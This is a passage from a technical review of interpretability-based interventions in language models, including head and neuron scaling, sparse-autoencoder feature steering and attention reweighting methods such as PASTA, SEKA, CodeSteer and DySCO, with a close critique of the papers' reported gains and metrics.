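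| Model and task | Input length (tokens) | Unmodified | One factor per head | One factor per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B, line retrieval | 23,000 | 54% | 100% | 92% |
| LongChat-7B, line retrieval | 31,000 | 32% | 80% | 88% |
| Vicuna-13B, line retrieval | 16,000 | 42% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, common words | 32,000 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, common words | 64,000 | 0.1% | 21.8% | 95.7% |

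These gains are far too large to be sampling error, even with 50 questions per length. The common-words scores are even more reliable because they come from 200 samples. Llama's factors were trained only on examples of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens but also worked on much longer inputs, though at 64,000 tokens only the per-channel version worked well. LongChat's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 42.53 to 42.34 with a factor per head and to 42.17 with a factor per channel.

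Because the training examples share the test's format, the model might just have learned how the task works. Lee and colleagues checked this by putting one solved example in LongChat's prompt. That raised accuracy at the longest length from 32% to 50%, so knowing the format could explain part of the gain but not most of it. They also tried LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training small additions to its weight matrices. It reached 80% with about 4.2 million trained parameters, the same score as training 1,024 head factors. For this task, most of what light fine-tuning can teach the model seems to be how much to scale each head's output.

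### Transfer between retrieval tasks

To find out whether the factors improve retrieval in general, Lee and colleagues trained them on one task and tested them on another. They used three tasks from RULER, a long-input benchmark: common words, frequent words (a similar counting task) and variable tracking, where the model follows a chain of assignments such as X = 5, Y = X.

Factors trained on either word-counting task improved performance on the other, but neither set transferred well to variable tracking. The factors therefore seem to strengthen something narrower than retrieval, perhaps a way of handling one kind of input. The researchers suggest that a general long-input model would need training examples from each category of task. Per-channel factors transferred better than per-head factors.

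The measure they used makes the size of the transfer hard to read. For factors trained on task A and tested on task B, it adds up the gains in B's score at every input length and divides by the range of B's original scores:

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \big(S_B(\ell, \theta_A) - S_B(\ell, \theta)\big)}{\max_{\ell} S_B(\ell, \theta) - \min_{\ell} S_B(\ell, \theta)}$$

Here $S_B(\ell, \theta)$ is the unmodified model's score on B at length ℓ, and $\theta_A$ is the model with factors trained on A. When the original scores on a task barely vary, the denominator of *T* is small, so a modest gain produces a large *T*. In Llama's per-channel results, training and testing on common words raised the score by an average of 49 points, which gives *T* = 2.5. On frequent words, the average gain was only 8 points, but *T* = 4.1. The sign of *T* shows whether the factors helped, but its size can't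 be compared between test tasks.

Gains on real documents were smaller. Lee and colleagues trained LongChat's factors on 50 trivia questions with long contexts, then tested the model on other question-answering sets. Head factors raised the average score for questions about one document from 31.9 to 33.3, and channel factors raised it to 35.5. For questions that draw on several documents, the average rose from 23.3 to 26.1 with head factors and to 31.3 with channel factors. Both kinds of factors slightly lowered the score on NarrativeQA, one of the eight sets.

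### Folding a factor into the weights

A fixed factor needn't slow the model down, because it can go into the output weights beforehand. Each head *h* has its own block of the layer's output matrix, $W_O^h$, which converts the head's list of channels, $z_h$, to the width of the stream. *ASGuard* (2025), which scales heads to defend a model against jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training), writes the operation in this form. The order of multiplication doesn't matter for a single number:

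$$(s\,z_h)\,W_O^h = z_h\,(s\,W_O^h)$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, a head's block has 128 rows and 4,096 columns. Applying SAMI with *s* = 1.4 means multiplying five of these blocks by 1.4 and saving the model, which changes about 2.6 million of the model's 8 billion weights. With channel factors, each of the 128 rows has its own multiplier.

The factor can go into the value matrix $W_V$ instead, but only when each head has its own value matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each value matrix, so scaling it would change all four heads. Lee and colleagues scale the output matrix for such models.

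Folding only works if the factor is the same for every token and every prompt, so the position-specific and input-dependent factors of Stoehr and colleagues have to be applied while the model runs. A folded factor also affects requests unrelated to the task it was chosen for, unless the user keeps the original version of the changed weights as well.

### Choosing the factor

In the pens example, no factor made the model answer both questions correctly. Over a whole benchmark, accuracy rises with *s* as long as each small increase corrects more answers than it spoils, and peaks where an increase would correct as many as it spoils. The best factor therefore depends on both the head and the mix of questions.

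A grid search finds this peak by trying candidate values. It is easy to run and measures accuracy directly, but it becomes impractical with more than a few separate factors, since ten values for each of five heads give 100,000 combinations. Using one factor for the whole group, as Su and colleagues did, avoids this problem but scales a very useful head by the same amount as a slightly useful one.

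Training removes this limit because it adjusts every head's factor at once. It starts from the previous section's gradient estimate of amplification, but uses the training error in place of the right token's lead. After every step, it recalculates the estimate with all the other factors at their new values. Recalculating matters because a head's role depends on which other heads are active, as Nam and colleagues found.

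Trained factors still depend on the learning rate, which the researcher chooses. With 50 training examples, Lee and colleagues got 68% on line retrieval with a learning rate of 0.005 and 90% with 0.03. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and with so few steps it probably limits how far the factors can move from 1. It deserves to be tuned as carefully as *s* in a grid search. This is easy on synthetic tasks, because the researcher can generate as many new validation questions as needed.

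Another shortcut is to reuse the scores from the search for components. Stoehr and colleagues took the scores that activation patching and attribution patching assigned to each place in the network and used them as α in the formula. In the example they show, varying β then pushed the model towards either answer without any training. Scores based only on each component's direct contribution to the logits didn't work.

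It isn't clear whether to use one scaling factor per head or one per channel. Lee and colleagues recommend one per channel, but *AttentionSwitch* (2026) found that one per head worked better on another task. Its method learns which heads to scale, and by how much, so that a model refuses jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests. Across five models, the wrongful refusal rate was 10.1% with one factor per head and 12.7% with one per channel, and both versions rejected about 96% of attacks. A single factor preserves the direction of a head's output, which may keep the change from affecting unrelated requests. Separate factors for each channel seem most useful when one channel of a head causes most of the harm, as in line retrieval.

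The studies also disagree on how many heads to scale. SAMI changes 0.5% of the heads in Llama, and *Head pursuit* (2025) reports that editing as few as 1% can reliably suppress or enhance a concept. But AttentionSwitch was much less robust to jailbreaks when it scaled only 1%, and its results were most consistent at 20% to 30%. More demanding behaviours may depend on more heads than mentioning a topic does.

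### Why weakening heads can help

If a head's direct effect favours the wrong answer, lowering *s* below 1 raises the right token's logit relative to the wrong one's. Suppose the wrong answer is ahead by 0.4 logits, and six heads each favour it by 0.8. Multiplying the output of all six by 0.9 shifts the difference by 6 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.48 logits, which puts the right answer ahead by 0.08. Amplifying useful heads could also correct the answer, but only if they carry a useful signal on that prompt.

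In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the right number was 24819, but the unmodified model wrote 24856. At the first digit where the answers differ, several heads favoured 5, though the right digit, 1, also had a visible peak in the logits. The trained head factors lowered the peak for 5 and raised the one for 1.

Switching off harmful heads can also raise the number of right answers. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) studied three StarCoder2 models, which complete computer code. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the heads' attention patterns whether the model's next token would be right, then switched off the heads that most influenced the classifier. They tested this on 1,000 tokens the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. In predicting the ends of lines, the best setting corrected up to 271 more tokens than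 it made wrong. Switching off random heads made the results gradually worse.

The test used equal numbers of right and wrong tokens, which overstates the benefit for a model that is usually right. A net gain of 271 could come from correcting 371 of the wrong tokens and spoiling 100 of the right ones. If the model is normally right 80% of the time, the same rates would correct 7.4% of all tokens and spoil 8%, leaving it slightly worse. The experiment also shows that it is hard to label heads as harmful. Switching off heads that the classifier associated with right answers also helped, and switching off too many heads (from about 100 to 400, depending on the model and task) spoiled every right answer without correcting any wrong one. The researchers suggest that several circuits compete within the model and that removing a few heads settles the competition. As the next step, they propose scaling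 heads up or down instead of removing them.

The same heads can appear to need strengthening on one test and weakening on another. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) identified heads that became part of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's reasoning circuit during a short period of reinforcement learning, then scaled those heads in the original model. Multiplying them by 1.3 raised the score on MATH from 56 to 60 but lowered it on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC. Halving them raised MATH even more, to 63, and AMC from 38.5 to 42.1, while AIME fell from 13.3 to 3.3. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that last drop is from four right answers to one. Because both factors raised the MATH score, the gain at 1.3 is poor evidence that the heads were too weak. Testing selected heads at factors below 1 as well as above it takes little compute and shows whether weakening them also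 helps.

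## Scaling neurons and learned features

Researchers can scale neurons in the same way as heads. The vector a head writes depends on what it has copied, while a neuron always writes the same vector, multiplied by an activation that varies with the prompt. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons and 384 heads, so researchers can choose what to amplify more precisely with neurons, but they are also more likely to pick one that improves accuracy only by chance.

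### Selective Neuron Amplification

In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) ran GPT-2 on prompts from a task, such as "What is 847+293?", and on descriptive sentences. For each neuron, they subtracted its mean activation on the descriptive sentences from its mean activation on the task prompts. They then took the neurons with the largest differences in one layer and multiplied their outputs.

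They tried all 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium, seven group sizes from 3 to 25 neurons, and twelve factors from 1.1 to 2.4. That makes 2,016 settings for each of 12 tasks, which were arithmetic, poetry, code and logic at three levels of difficulty. (Anyone repeating this should check where the scaling happens. The paper places it at the "feed-forward output", but in GPT-2 Medium that vector has 1,024 entries and none of them is a neuron. The 4,096 neuron activations come one step earlier.)

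On the five tasks where the model gave the right token a probability below 0.07, the mean gain was 27.85% and the largest was 70.3%. On the seven tasks where that probability was above 0.10, gains rarely exceeded 7%. The rank correlation between baseline probability and gain was −0.762. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that amplification works where a circuit is underused and fails where it is saturated, so a user should measure the model's confidence before trying it.

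These gains are relative changes in the probability of one token:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

These gains are in the probability of the correct token, not in accuracy. On arithmetic, that probability started between 0.003 and 0.026, and a 70% rise from 0.026 only reaches 0.044. The model still assigns more than 95% of the probability to other tokens, so it will usually answer incorrectly.

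Dividing by the baseline also makes gains from low baselines look larger. Suppose scaling adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and changes nothing else. A probability of 0.01 becomes 0.016, a 64% gain, while a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.52, a 31% gain, even though the second change is far more likely to alter an answer.

How much of the reported trend does this explain? One can convert two of the averages into other units, taking the likeliest arithmetic task and a code task with a baseline of 0.40:

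| Task | Probability before and after | Relative gain | Gain in percentage points | Equivalent push in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, at the low-confidence mean | 0.026 → 0.033 | 27.85% | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Code, at its average gain | 0.400 → 0.413 | 3.2% | 1.3 | 0.05 |

In percentage points, the order reverses and the "saturated" task gained more than arithmetic. In logits, the fairer unit here, arithmetic still gained about five times as much. The choice of metric therefore exaggerates the trend but probably doesn't create all of it. The mean gain of 179% in the follow-up on Pythia-160M should be read with the same caution, because the baselines were between 0.0002 and 0.0032. Even the highest would end up below 0.01 after a gain of that size.

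The correlation is also based on only 12 tasks, and they aren't independent. All three arithmetic tasks have low baselines, all six code and logic tasks have high ones, and only the poetry tasks include both. The data therefore only weakly support the paper's claim that confidence is a better predictor than task type, because the two are so closely tied. The ordinary linear correlation was −0.503, which is not significant (*p* = 0.095), though a rank correlation is a reasonable choice with 12 points.

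The choice of neurons is another concern, because a difference in mean activation is only a correlation. A neuron that merely detects digits would meet this criterion whether or not it helps the model add. The sweep measures the effect of scaling the chosen neurons, but Akhtar and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons from the same layer. However, layer 8 gave the best results for arithmetic at all three levels of difficulty, which would be unlikely if the gains were noise.

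Scaling 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 lowered "poetry fluency" by 8 to 12 percentage points, while scaling poetry neurons in layer 21 did not affect arithmetic. This asymmetry makes sense because layer 8's output feeds into layer 21, but not the reverse. However, fluency isn't one of the four measures the paper defines, and the reported drop is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere that the layer 8 intervention has almost no effect on poetry.

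Only the last experiment measures accuracy. GPT-2 Medium labelled 200 film-review sentences as positive or negative, and the researchers grouped the sentences by the gap between the two labels' logits. For the 66 sentences with a gap below about 0.6 logits, accuracy rose from 34.8% to as much as 93.9%. For the most confident group, with gaps above about 1.4 logits, accuracy didn't change in any of 60 settings. A shift of about one logit would produce both results, though it took scaling factors of around 12 to cause a shift that large.

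Part of this gain may come from a shift towards one label. An accuracy of 34.8% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model leaned towards the wrong label on the close sentences. If most of the 66 shared one true label, pushing every sentence towards that label would raise accuracy without the model reading any of them better. A breakdown by label would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

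### Acoustic neurons

A stronger case for scaling neurons comes from models that take speech as input. An audio encoder turns the sound into vectors, which a language model reads along with a written question. These models understand the words well but often miss the speaker's emotion, age or tone. *Encoder-Side Neuron Identification and Amplification for Acoustic Perception in Large Audio-Language Models* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method intended to correct this, called Identifying and Amplifying Acoustic Neurons (IAAN).

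IAAN runs the encoder on the clip and again on random noise of the same length and roughly the same loudness. Each neuron's score is the difference between its peak activations:

$$q_i = \max_t n_i^{\text{clip}}(t) - \max_t n_i^{\text{noise}}(t)$$

Here $n_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $t$ runs over the moments of the recording. IAAN multiplies the activations of the top 50 or 200 neurons by 12 or 16, depending on the model. These are at most 0.12% of the encoder's neurons, and the method selects a new set for each clip without using labels.

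Huang and colleagues tested the modified models on VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about ten attributes of speech. The words always contradict the voice, as when a man's voice says the speaker is a woman, and the correct answer matches the voice. Average accuracy rose by 25.7 points for Audio-Flamingo-3, 21.4 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 9.7 for Kimi-Audio. Huang and colleagues chose the number of neurons and the scaling factor using 190 sarcastic clips from a different dataset, so they did not tune these settings on the test questions. Nearly 90% of the settings they tried would have beaten the unmodified models.

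They also ran three controls inside the encoder:

| Neurons amplified | Audio-Flamingo-3 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 7.6% | 21.2% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 13.2% | 7.8% | 24.6% |
| Every neuron in one layer | 12.4% | 7.8% | 21.5% |
| Top-scoring neurons in that layer only | 37.2% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
| Top-scoring neurons anywhere (IAAN) | 38.8% | 29.0% | 30.9% |

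Amplifying the whole layer that holds most of IAAN's neurons gave no gain, so choosing the right layer isn't enough. Restricting the search to that layer kept nearly all of the gain on two models but lost it on Kimi, whose high-scoring neurons are spread over many layers. Amplifying random neurons gave no gain on two models, but on Kimi it gave 3.4 points, compared with 9.7 for IAAN.

A stricter random control would use neurons whose activations are similar to those of the high-scoring neurons. A neuron with a high score has, almost by definition, a strong activation on the clip, so multiplying that activation by 12 changes the encoder's output substantially. Many random neurons may have activations near zero, so scaling them would change little.

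Random guessing would score about 27.5% on this benchmark, because nine attributes have four options and gender has two. The unmodified models score far below that because the words bias them toward one particular wrong option. An intervention that only reduced this bias could therefore raise accuracy to about 27.5% without making the models any better at recognizing the attributes from the audio. Qwen and Kimi end up only slightly above 27.5%, so most of their improvement could have come from reducing the bias.

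Huang and colleagues also recorded how often each model chose the option the words implied, which allows a rough check of where the gains come from. Among each model's other answers, the share that was correct rose from 53% to 65% on Audio-Flamingo-3 and from 33% to 56% on Qwen, so those two models do seem to extract more from the audio. On Kimi the share fell from 59% to 54%, so its gain may come mostly from following the words less. Kimi's accuracy on emotion also dropped from 83.5% to 18.0%, while its accuracy on all nine other attributes improved.

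Two further comparisons support the idea that the useful signal is in the encoder. Applying the same scoring rule to neurons in the language model left the three models near their baselines. Other researchers had already fine-tuned a version of Audio-Flamingo-3 to listen to the voice, and IAAN improved it from 70.5% to 75.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from intonation, the attribute on which the fine-tuned model was weakest.

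### Setting arithmetic neurons instead of scaling them

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, used activation patching to measure the causal effect of individual neurons in Llama3-8B on sums such as "120+16=". They kept the 320 neurons with the largest effects in the upper half of the network. Setting those to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random neurons to zero left it at 92.1%.

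Next they tried to change the answer to a particular wrong number. They trained a small linear classifier to predict the last digit of the sum from the 320 activations. It was over 90% accurate, and they used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To turn 136 into 137, they set the 50 neurons ranked highest for 6 to zero, and the 50 ranked highest for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

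Averaged over all pairs of digits, this worked on 81.4% of sums for the ones place and 68.1% for the tens. Some changes were much harder than others. Turning a final 0 into a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but turning it into a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. The ones-place average was lower on Llama3.2-3B (49.4%) and Llama3-70B (42.3%).

None of this is amplification. Many of these neurons carry information in the level of their activation, so amplifying them can change that information instead of making it clearer. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is near −3 when a sum ends in 7 and near −1.5 otherwise. Doubling the activation on a sum that ends in 6 gives about −3, the level that indicates a 7.

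Picking neurons by how strongly they activate has a similar weakness. Du and colleagues tried an earlier method, which labels a neuron by the prompts that activate it most, and could label only 66 of the 320. A search by mean activation, like the one in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, might miss many of the rest.

The technique corrected 213 of the 388 sums where the model got the last digit wrong. This is evidence that the neurons control the answer, but it doesn't give a way to make the model better at new sums, because somebody has to know the right digit to decide which neurons to set.

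### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Some researchers avoid neurons because of superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting unrelated concepts share them. If that is right, scaling one neuron will often strengthen something irrelevant. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts. It takes the activations *h* at one point in the model and rebuilds them from a small number of learned directions:

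$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of *z* is the activation of one feature, and φ is a simple function that sets most entries to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features, $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$. Feature *k* writes one fixed vector $w_k$, the *k*-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so it acts much like a neuron whose direction was learned after the language model was trained.

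In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a model reason. They gave six models 1,000 GSM8K training questions, once with a direct-answer prompt and once with a chain-of-thought prompt, and listed the features whose activation at the first generated token differed most between the two prompts. This list was based on correlation, but they then steered each candidate separately and kept only those that helped.

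To steer a feature, they add a multiple of its typical size to its value before φ. Multiplying would do nothing to a feature that is off, and on a direct-answer prompt the feature may well be off. They then pass only the difference back to the model:

$$\tilde h = h + (\hat h_{\text{steered}} - \hat h) = h + (\tilde z_k - z_k)\,w_k$$

The second equality holds when φ treats each feature separately. Subtracting $\hat h$ cancels the autoencoder's errors in reconstructing *h*. The result is closer to adding a steering direction than to scaling a component. They did this at one layer, and only while the model produced its first token.

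| Model | Direct answer | Direct, steered | Chain of thought | Average tokens written, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 17, 83, 234 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 12, 53, 268 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 14, 357, 400 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 32, 141, 421 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 6, 243, 193 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 5, 101, 181 |

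These GSM8K gains are very large, but the last column shows that most of them come from the steered models writing out their working. The feature seems to trigger chain-of-thought reasoning, which then improves accuracy as it usually does. The fair comparison is with simply asking the model to show its working. Steering was more accurate than that only on the smallest model, by 0.9 points, though it used fewer tokens on five of the six models, sometimes far fewer.

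Steering on top of a chain-of-thought prompt better tests whether the feature adds anything beyond the prompt. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 79.3% to 84.1% and Gemma-3-4B's from 78.1% to 82.8%. The other four models' scores changed by less than 1.5 points.

On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, steering lowered accuracy on four of the six models, and the chain-of-thought prompt lowered it on all six. Several of the average lengths for chain-of-thought answers are just under 512 tokens, with very little spread. A length limit probably cut off many of those answers, so these scores are weak evidence of whether reasoning helps on such questions.

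The feature may represent reasoning, or only the way reasoning usually begins. He and colleagues argue that their features aren't tied to particular wording, and suppressing them lowered accuracy even with a chain-of-thought prompt. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, are much more sceptical of features found by this kind of contrast. They tested the top candidates in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and no feature passed every test. They first inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text with no reasoning in it, which activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrased real reasoning so that it no longer did.

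Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why this should happen. With perpendicular directions and an absolute-value penalty of weight λ, the best code shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. Suppose λ = 1. A recurring word such as "wait" contributes 3 along one direction, and the reasoning itself contributes 0.3 along each of 100 others, so both parts have a total length of 3. The code keeps the word at 2.5 but sets all 100 reasoning coordinates to zero. They present this as a simplified model of decoding, not a description of how real autoencoders train.

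The two papers disagree less than they appear to. A feature that makes the model open with "First, let's" would fail Ma and colleagues' tests but could still raise GSM8K accuracy by 50 points, because a model that opens this way tends to continue step by step. But Ma and colleagues' small steering test changed benchmark scores very little, so contrasting reasoning with non-reasoning text won't reliably find a feature worth steering.

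### Whether neurons are sensible units

In the autumn of 2026, several studies argued that single neurons can be useful, although most interpretability researchers had thought for several years that they mixed too many unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the superposition account altogether. He argues that the classic examples of unrelated concepts sharing neurons came from poor tools and flawed architectures. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation, and he estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. He warns that this figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and what one considers a single function.

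In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many expert sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where that neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

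In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret a neuron by what it writes instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two questions seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" both times. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

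That is encouraging for amplification, because scaling a neuron will seldom boost something unrelated within a single prompt. But a fixed factor applies to every prompt, including those where the neuron has a different function. IAAN partly avoids this problem by reselecting neurons for each clip.

If neurons are usable, there is less reason to train an autoencoder first. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that the vectors that neurons write steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Using neurons saves the work of training autoencoders, which He and colleagues had to do from scratch for their two Qwen models.

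Sceptical replies question how far these results generalize. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how clean a neuron looks depends on the prompts used to test it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number rises, and the largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

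For amplification, the number is probably the more important of the two. If a larger model spreads each prediction over more neurons, a group of 25 has less influence on the answer, and a researcher has to scale more neurons or use a bigger factor. The evidence from arithmetic is inconclusive. Du and colleagues had less control over the 70-billion-parameter Llama than over the 8-billion one, but they also had less control over the 3-billion one.

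## Changing where selected heads attend

Scaling up a head's output makes the model rely more on whatever the head has copied. This doesn't help if the head is copying from the wrong part of the prompt. Attention reweighting raises the head's attention weights on chosen tokens, so that it copies more from them.

### A three-token example

To reweight a head, multiply its attention weight on each token *j* by a factor $m_j$, then divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1 again:

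$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{m_j\,\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_k m_k\,\alpha_{ik}}$$

The factor is above 1 for the chosen tokens and 1 for the rest. A softmax computes these weights from a score for each token, so adding $\log m_j$ to token $j$'s score before the softmax has the same effect.

In the first pens question, Ana's box holds 12 pens and Ben's holds 9. Suppose a head attends to only three tokens. Attending only to "12" would put the right answer ahead by 2 logits, and attending only to "9" would put it behind by 2. The factor for "12" is 4.

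| Token | Effect on the right answer's lead, at full attention | Weight before | Weight times factor | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 9 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| pens | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.19 |

Before the change, the head contributes 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.6 logits, so it favours the wrong answer. Doubling its output would make the contribution −1.2, while reweighting its attention makes it about +0.38. Amplifying the head by a positive factor could not do this, because it never changes the sign of the head's direct contribution.

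This requires a way to identify "12" as the token that matters. In the methods below, the choice comes from a user, an analysis of the text, or other heads in the model.

### Text that the user marks

Much of the later work builds on PASTA, a method Zhang, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2024). The user marks part of the prompt, such as an instruction. In the selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01 and renormalises, which has the same effect as multiplying the marked tokens' weights by 100. For example, marked text that had 5% of a head's attention ends up with 84%.

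Zhang and colleagues chose heads by steering each one on its own and scoring the model on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks. They kept the heads that ranked in the top 300, 400 or 500 on every task. For LLaMA-7B, an early open model with 1,024 heads, this means running about 4 million test prompts and leaves 25 to 86 heads, depending on the cutoff. The search takes a lot of compute, but unlike ablation, it tests the intervention itself. The rankings still contain a lot of noise. If the four rankings were unrelated, about 58 heads would make the top 500 on all of them by chance, compared with the 86 that did.

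The tasks were answering in JSON (a structured data format), replacing "he" and "she" with "they", naming a person's occupation from a biography, and using a new fact that contradicts an old one. LLaMA-7B averaged 95.5 with PASTA and 73.5 with three solved examples in the prompt. The paper reports this 22-point difference as a 22% average gain. However, the heads were selected partly using the task being tested. When that task was left out of the selection, the average was 85.9, a gain of 12 points.

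Too much emphasis can do harm. Steering every head made LLaMA's JSON formatting worse than no steering. On GPT-J, another early model, PASTA raised the share of valid JSON answers from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share that also gave the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Extra attention to the instruction leaves less for the biography that contains the answer. In the occupation and new-fact tasks, the marked text contains the answer, so those scores show that a model can use text that somebody has already found for it.

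PASTA has had mixed results on newer models. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried it on five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. On Qwen3-4B, the new fact beat the old one 97% of the time, up from 45%. But Gemma3-12B's pronoun score fell from 93.9 to 68.5. When the answer was in one of 30 passages, PASTA generally did worse than the unmodified model. It also nearly tripled the time per prompt, from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds, because it needs the full table of attention weights, which fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store.

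Their own method, SEKA, edits the keys, the vectors a head compares with the current token to score each earlier token. It strengthens the part of a marked token's key that lies along directions associated with relevance, which changes the score before the softmax. This added only 0.03 seconds, and the new fact won at least 98% of the time on all five models. Selecting heads did not always help. With random directions in place of learned ones, Qwen3-4B's pronoun score was 90 when only selected heads were edited and 42 when all were. On the new-fact task, Qwen3-14B scored higher with all heads edited (95) than with only selected heads edited (86).

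### Text that a program marks

CodeSteer, introduced in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026), automatically selects the text to emphasise instead of relying on the user. It finds the code that both depends on the input and affects the output, then raises attention to that code in about a quarter of the heads in some late layers. The researchers tested it on Java programs that they had obfuscated with meaningless names, useless code and similar changes. The models had to judge whether statements about each program's behaviour were true. CodeSteer raised accuracy by 3 to 13 points across four models and two datasets. Naming the same code in the prompt and asking the model to focus on it helped less in nearly every case.

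The largest gain, from 64.0% to 77.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, may not come entirely from better reading of the code. About 70% of it comes from programs with renamed identifiers, where the unsteered model scored 40%, which is worse than guessing on true-or-false questions. Steering may therefore have removed a bias towards one answer as well as improving how the model reads code. The gains were 4 to 6 points on the other three ways of disguising the programs. Rong and colleagues also found that steered models wrote longer reasoning, which could account for part of the improvement.

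### DySCO: retrieval heads choose the text

PASTA and CodeSteer select the important parts of the prompt before the model starts answering, but in a long problem the relevant text changes from step to step. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the task of finding a route of four connections in a prompt that lists hundreds of one-way connections between cities. Each step is a simple lookup, yet Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step falls from over 90% to about 20% as the list grows to 32,000 tokens. At most steps, a few retrieval heads still rank the right connection among the top 5%, but the share of attention they give it shrinks.

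DySCO takes these heads from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. Their score measures how much attention a head pays to the passage *d* that holds the evidence, averaged over the tokens of the question *q*:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in d}\alpha_{ij}$$

Fewer than 100 examples are enough to score the heads, and each needs a label for the right passage but no answer. Unlike the standard token-matching detector, the score doesn't require a head to copy words into the answer. When the researchers disabled the 32 top-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model almost completely failed to find a fact hidden in a long text. Disabling 32 heads chosen by token matching did much less damage. The two sets had only eight heads in common.

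For every new token it generates, DySCO goes through three steps:

1. It runs the model up to the middle layers, where the retrieval heads are, and averages their attention into a relevance score for each earlier token. It blends this with the score from the previous step.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of the relevance, up to a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.
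3. It runs the whole model with $\log \beta$ added to the attention scores of those tokens in every head.

DySCO therefore uses the selected heads only to choose the text, and then makes all the heads attend to it more. Gema and colleagues objected that attention-based detectors ignore what a head writes. QRscore doesn't measure this either, but the omission matters less when the heads are used only to choose text. The factor β is 2 or 2.5. At 2.5, tokens with 10% of a head's attention end up with about 22%. Both values are far smaller than PASTA's factor of 100, which may be why DySCO can reweight every head without the same harm.

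DySCO needs no training, unlike SEAL, which learns fixed factors for head outputs. In the table, MRCR requires finding one conversation among many similar ones, LongBench v2 reasoning over real documents, and HotpotQA answering questions that combine several passages.

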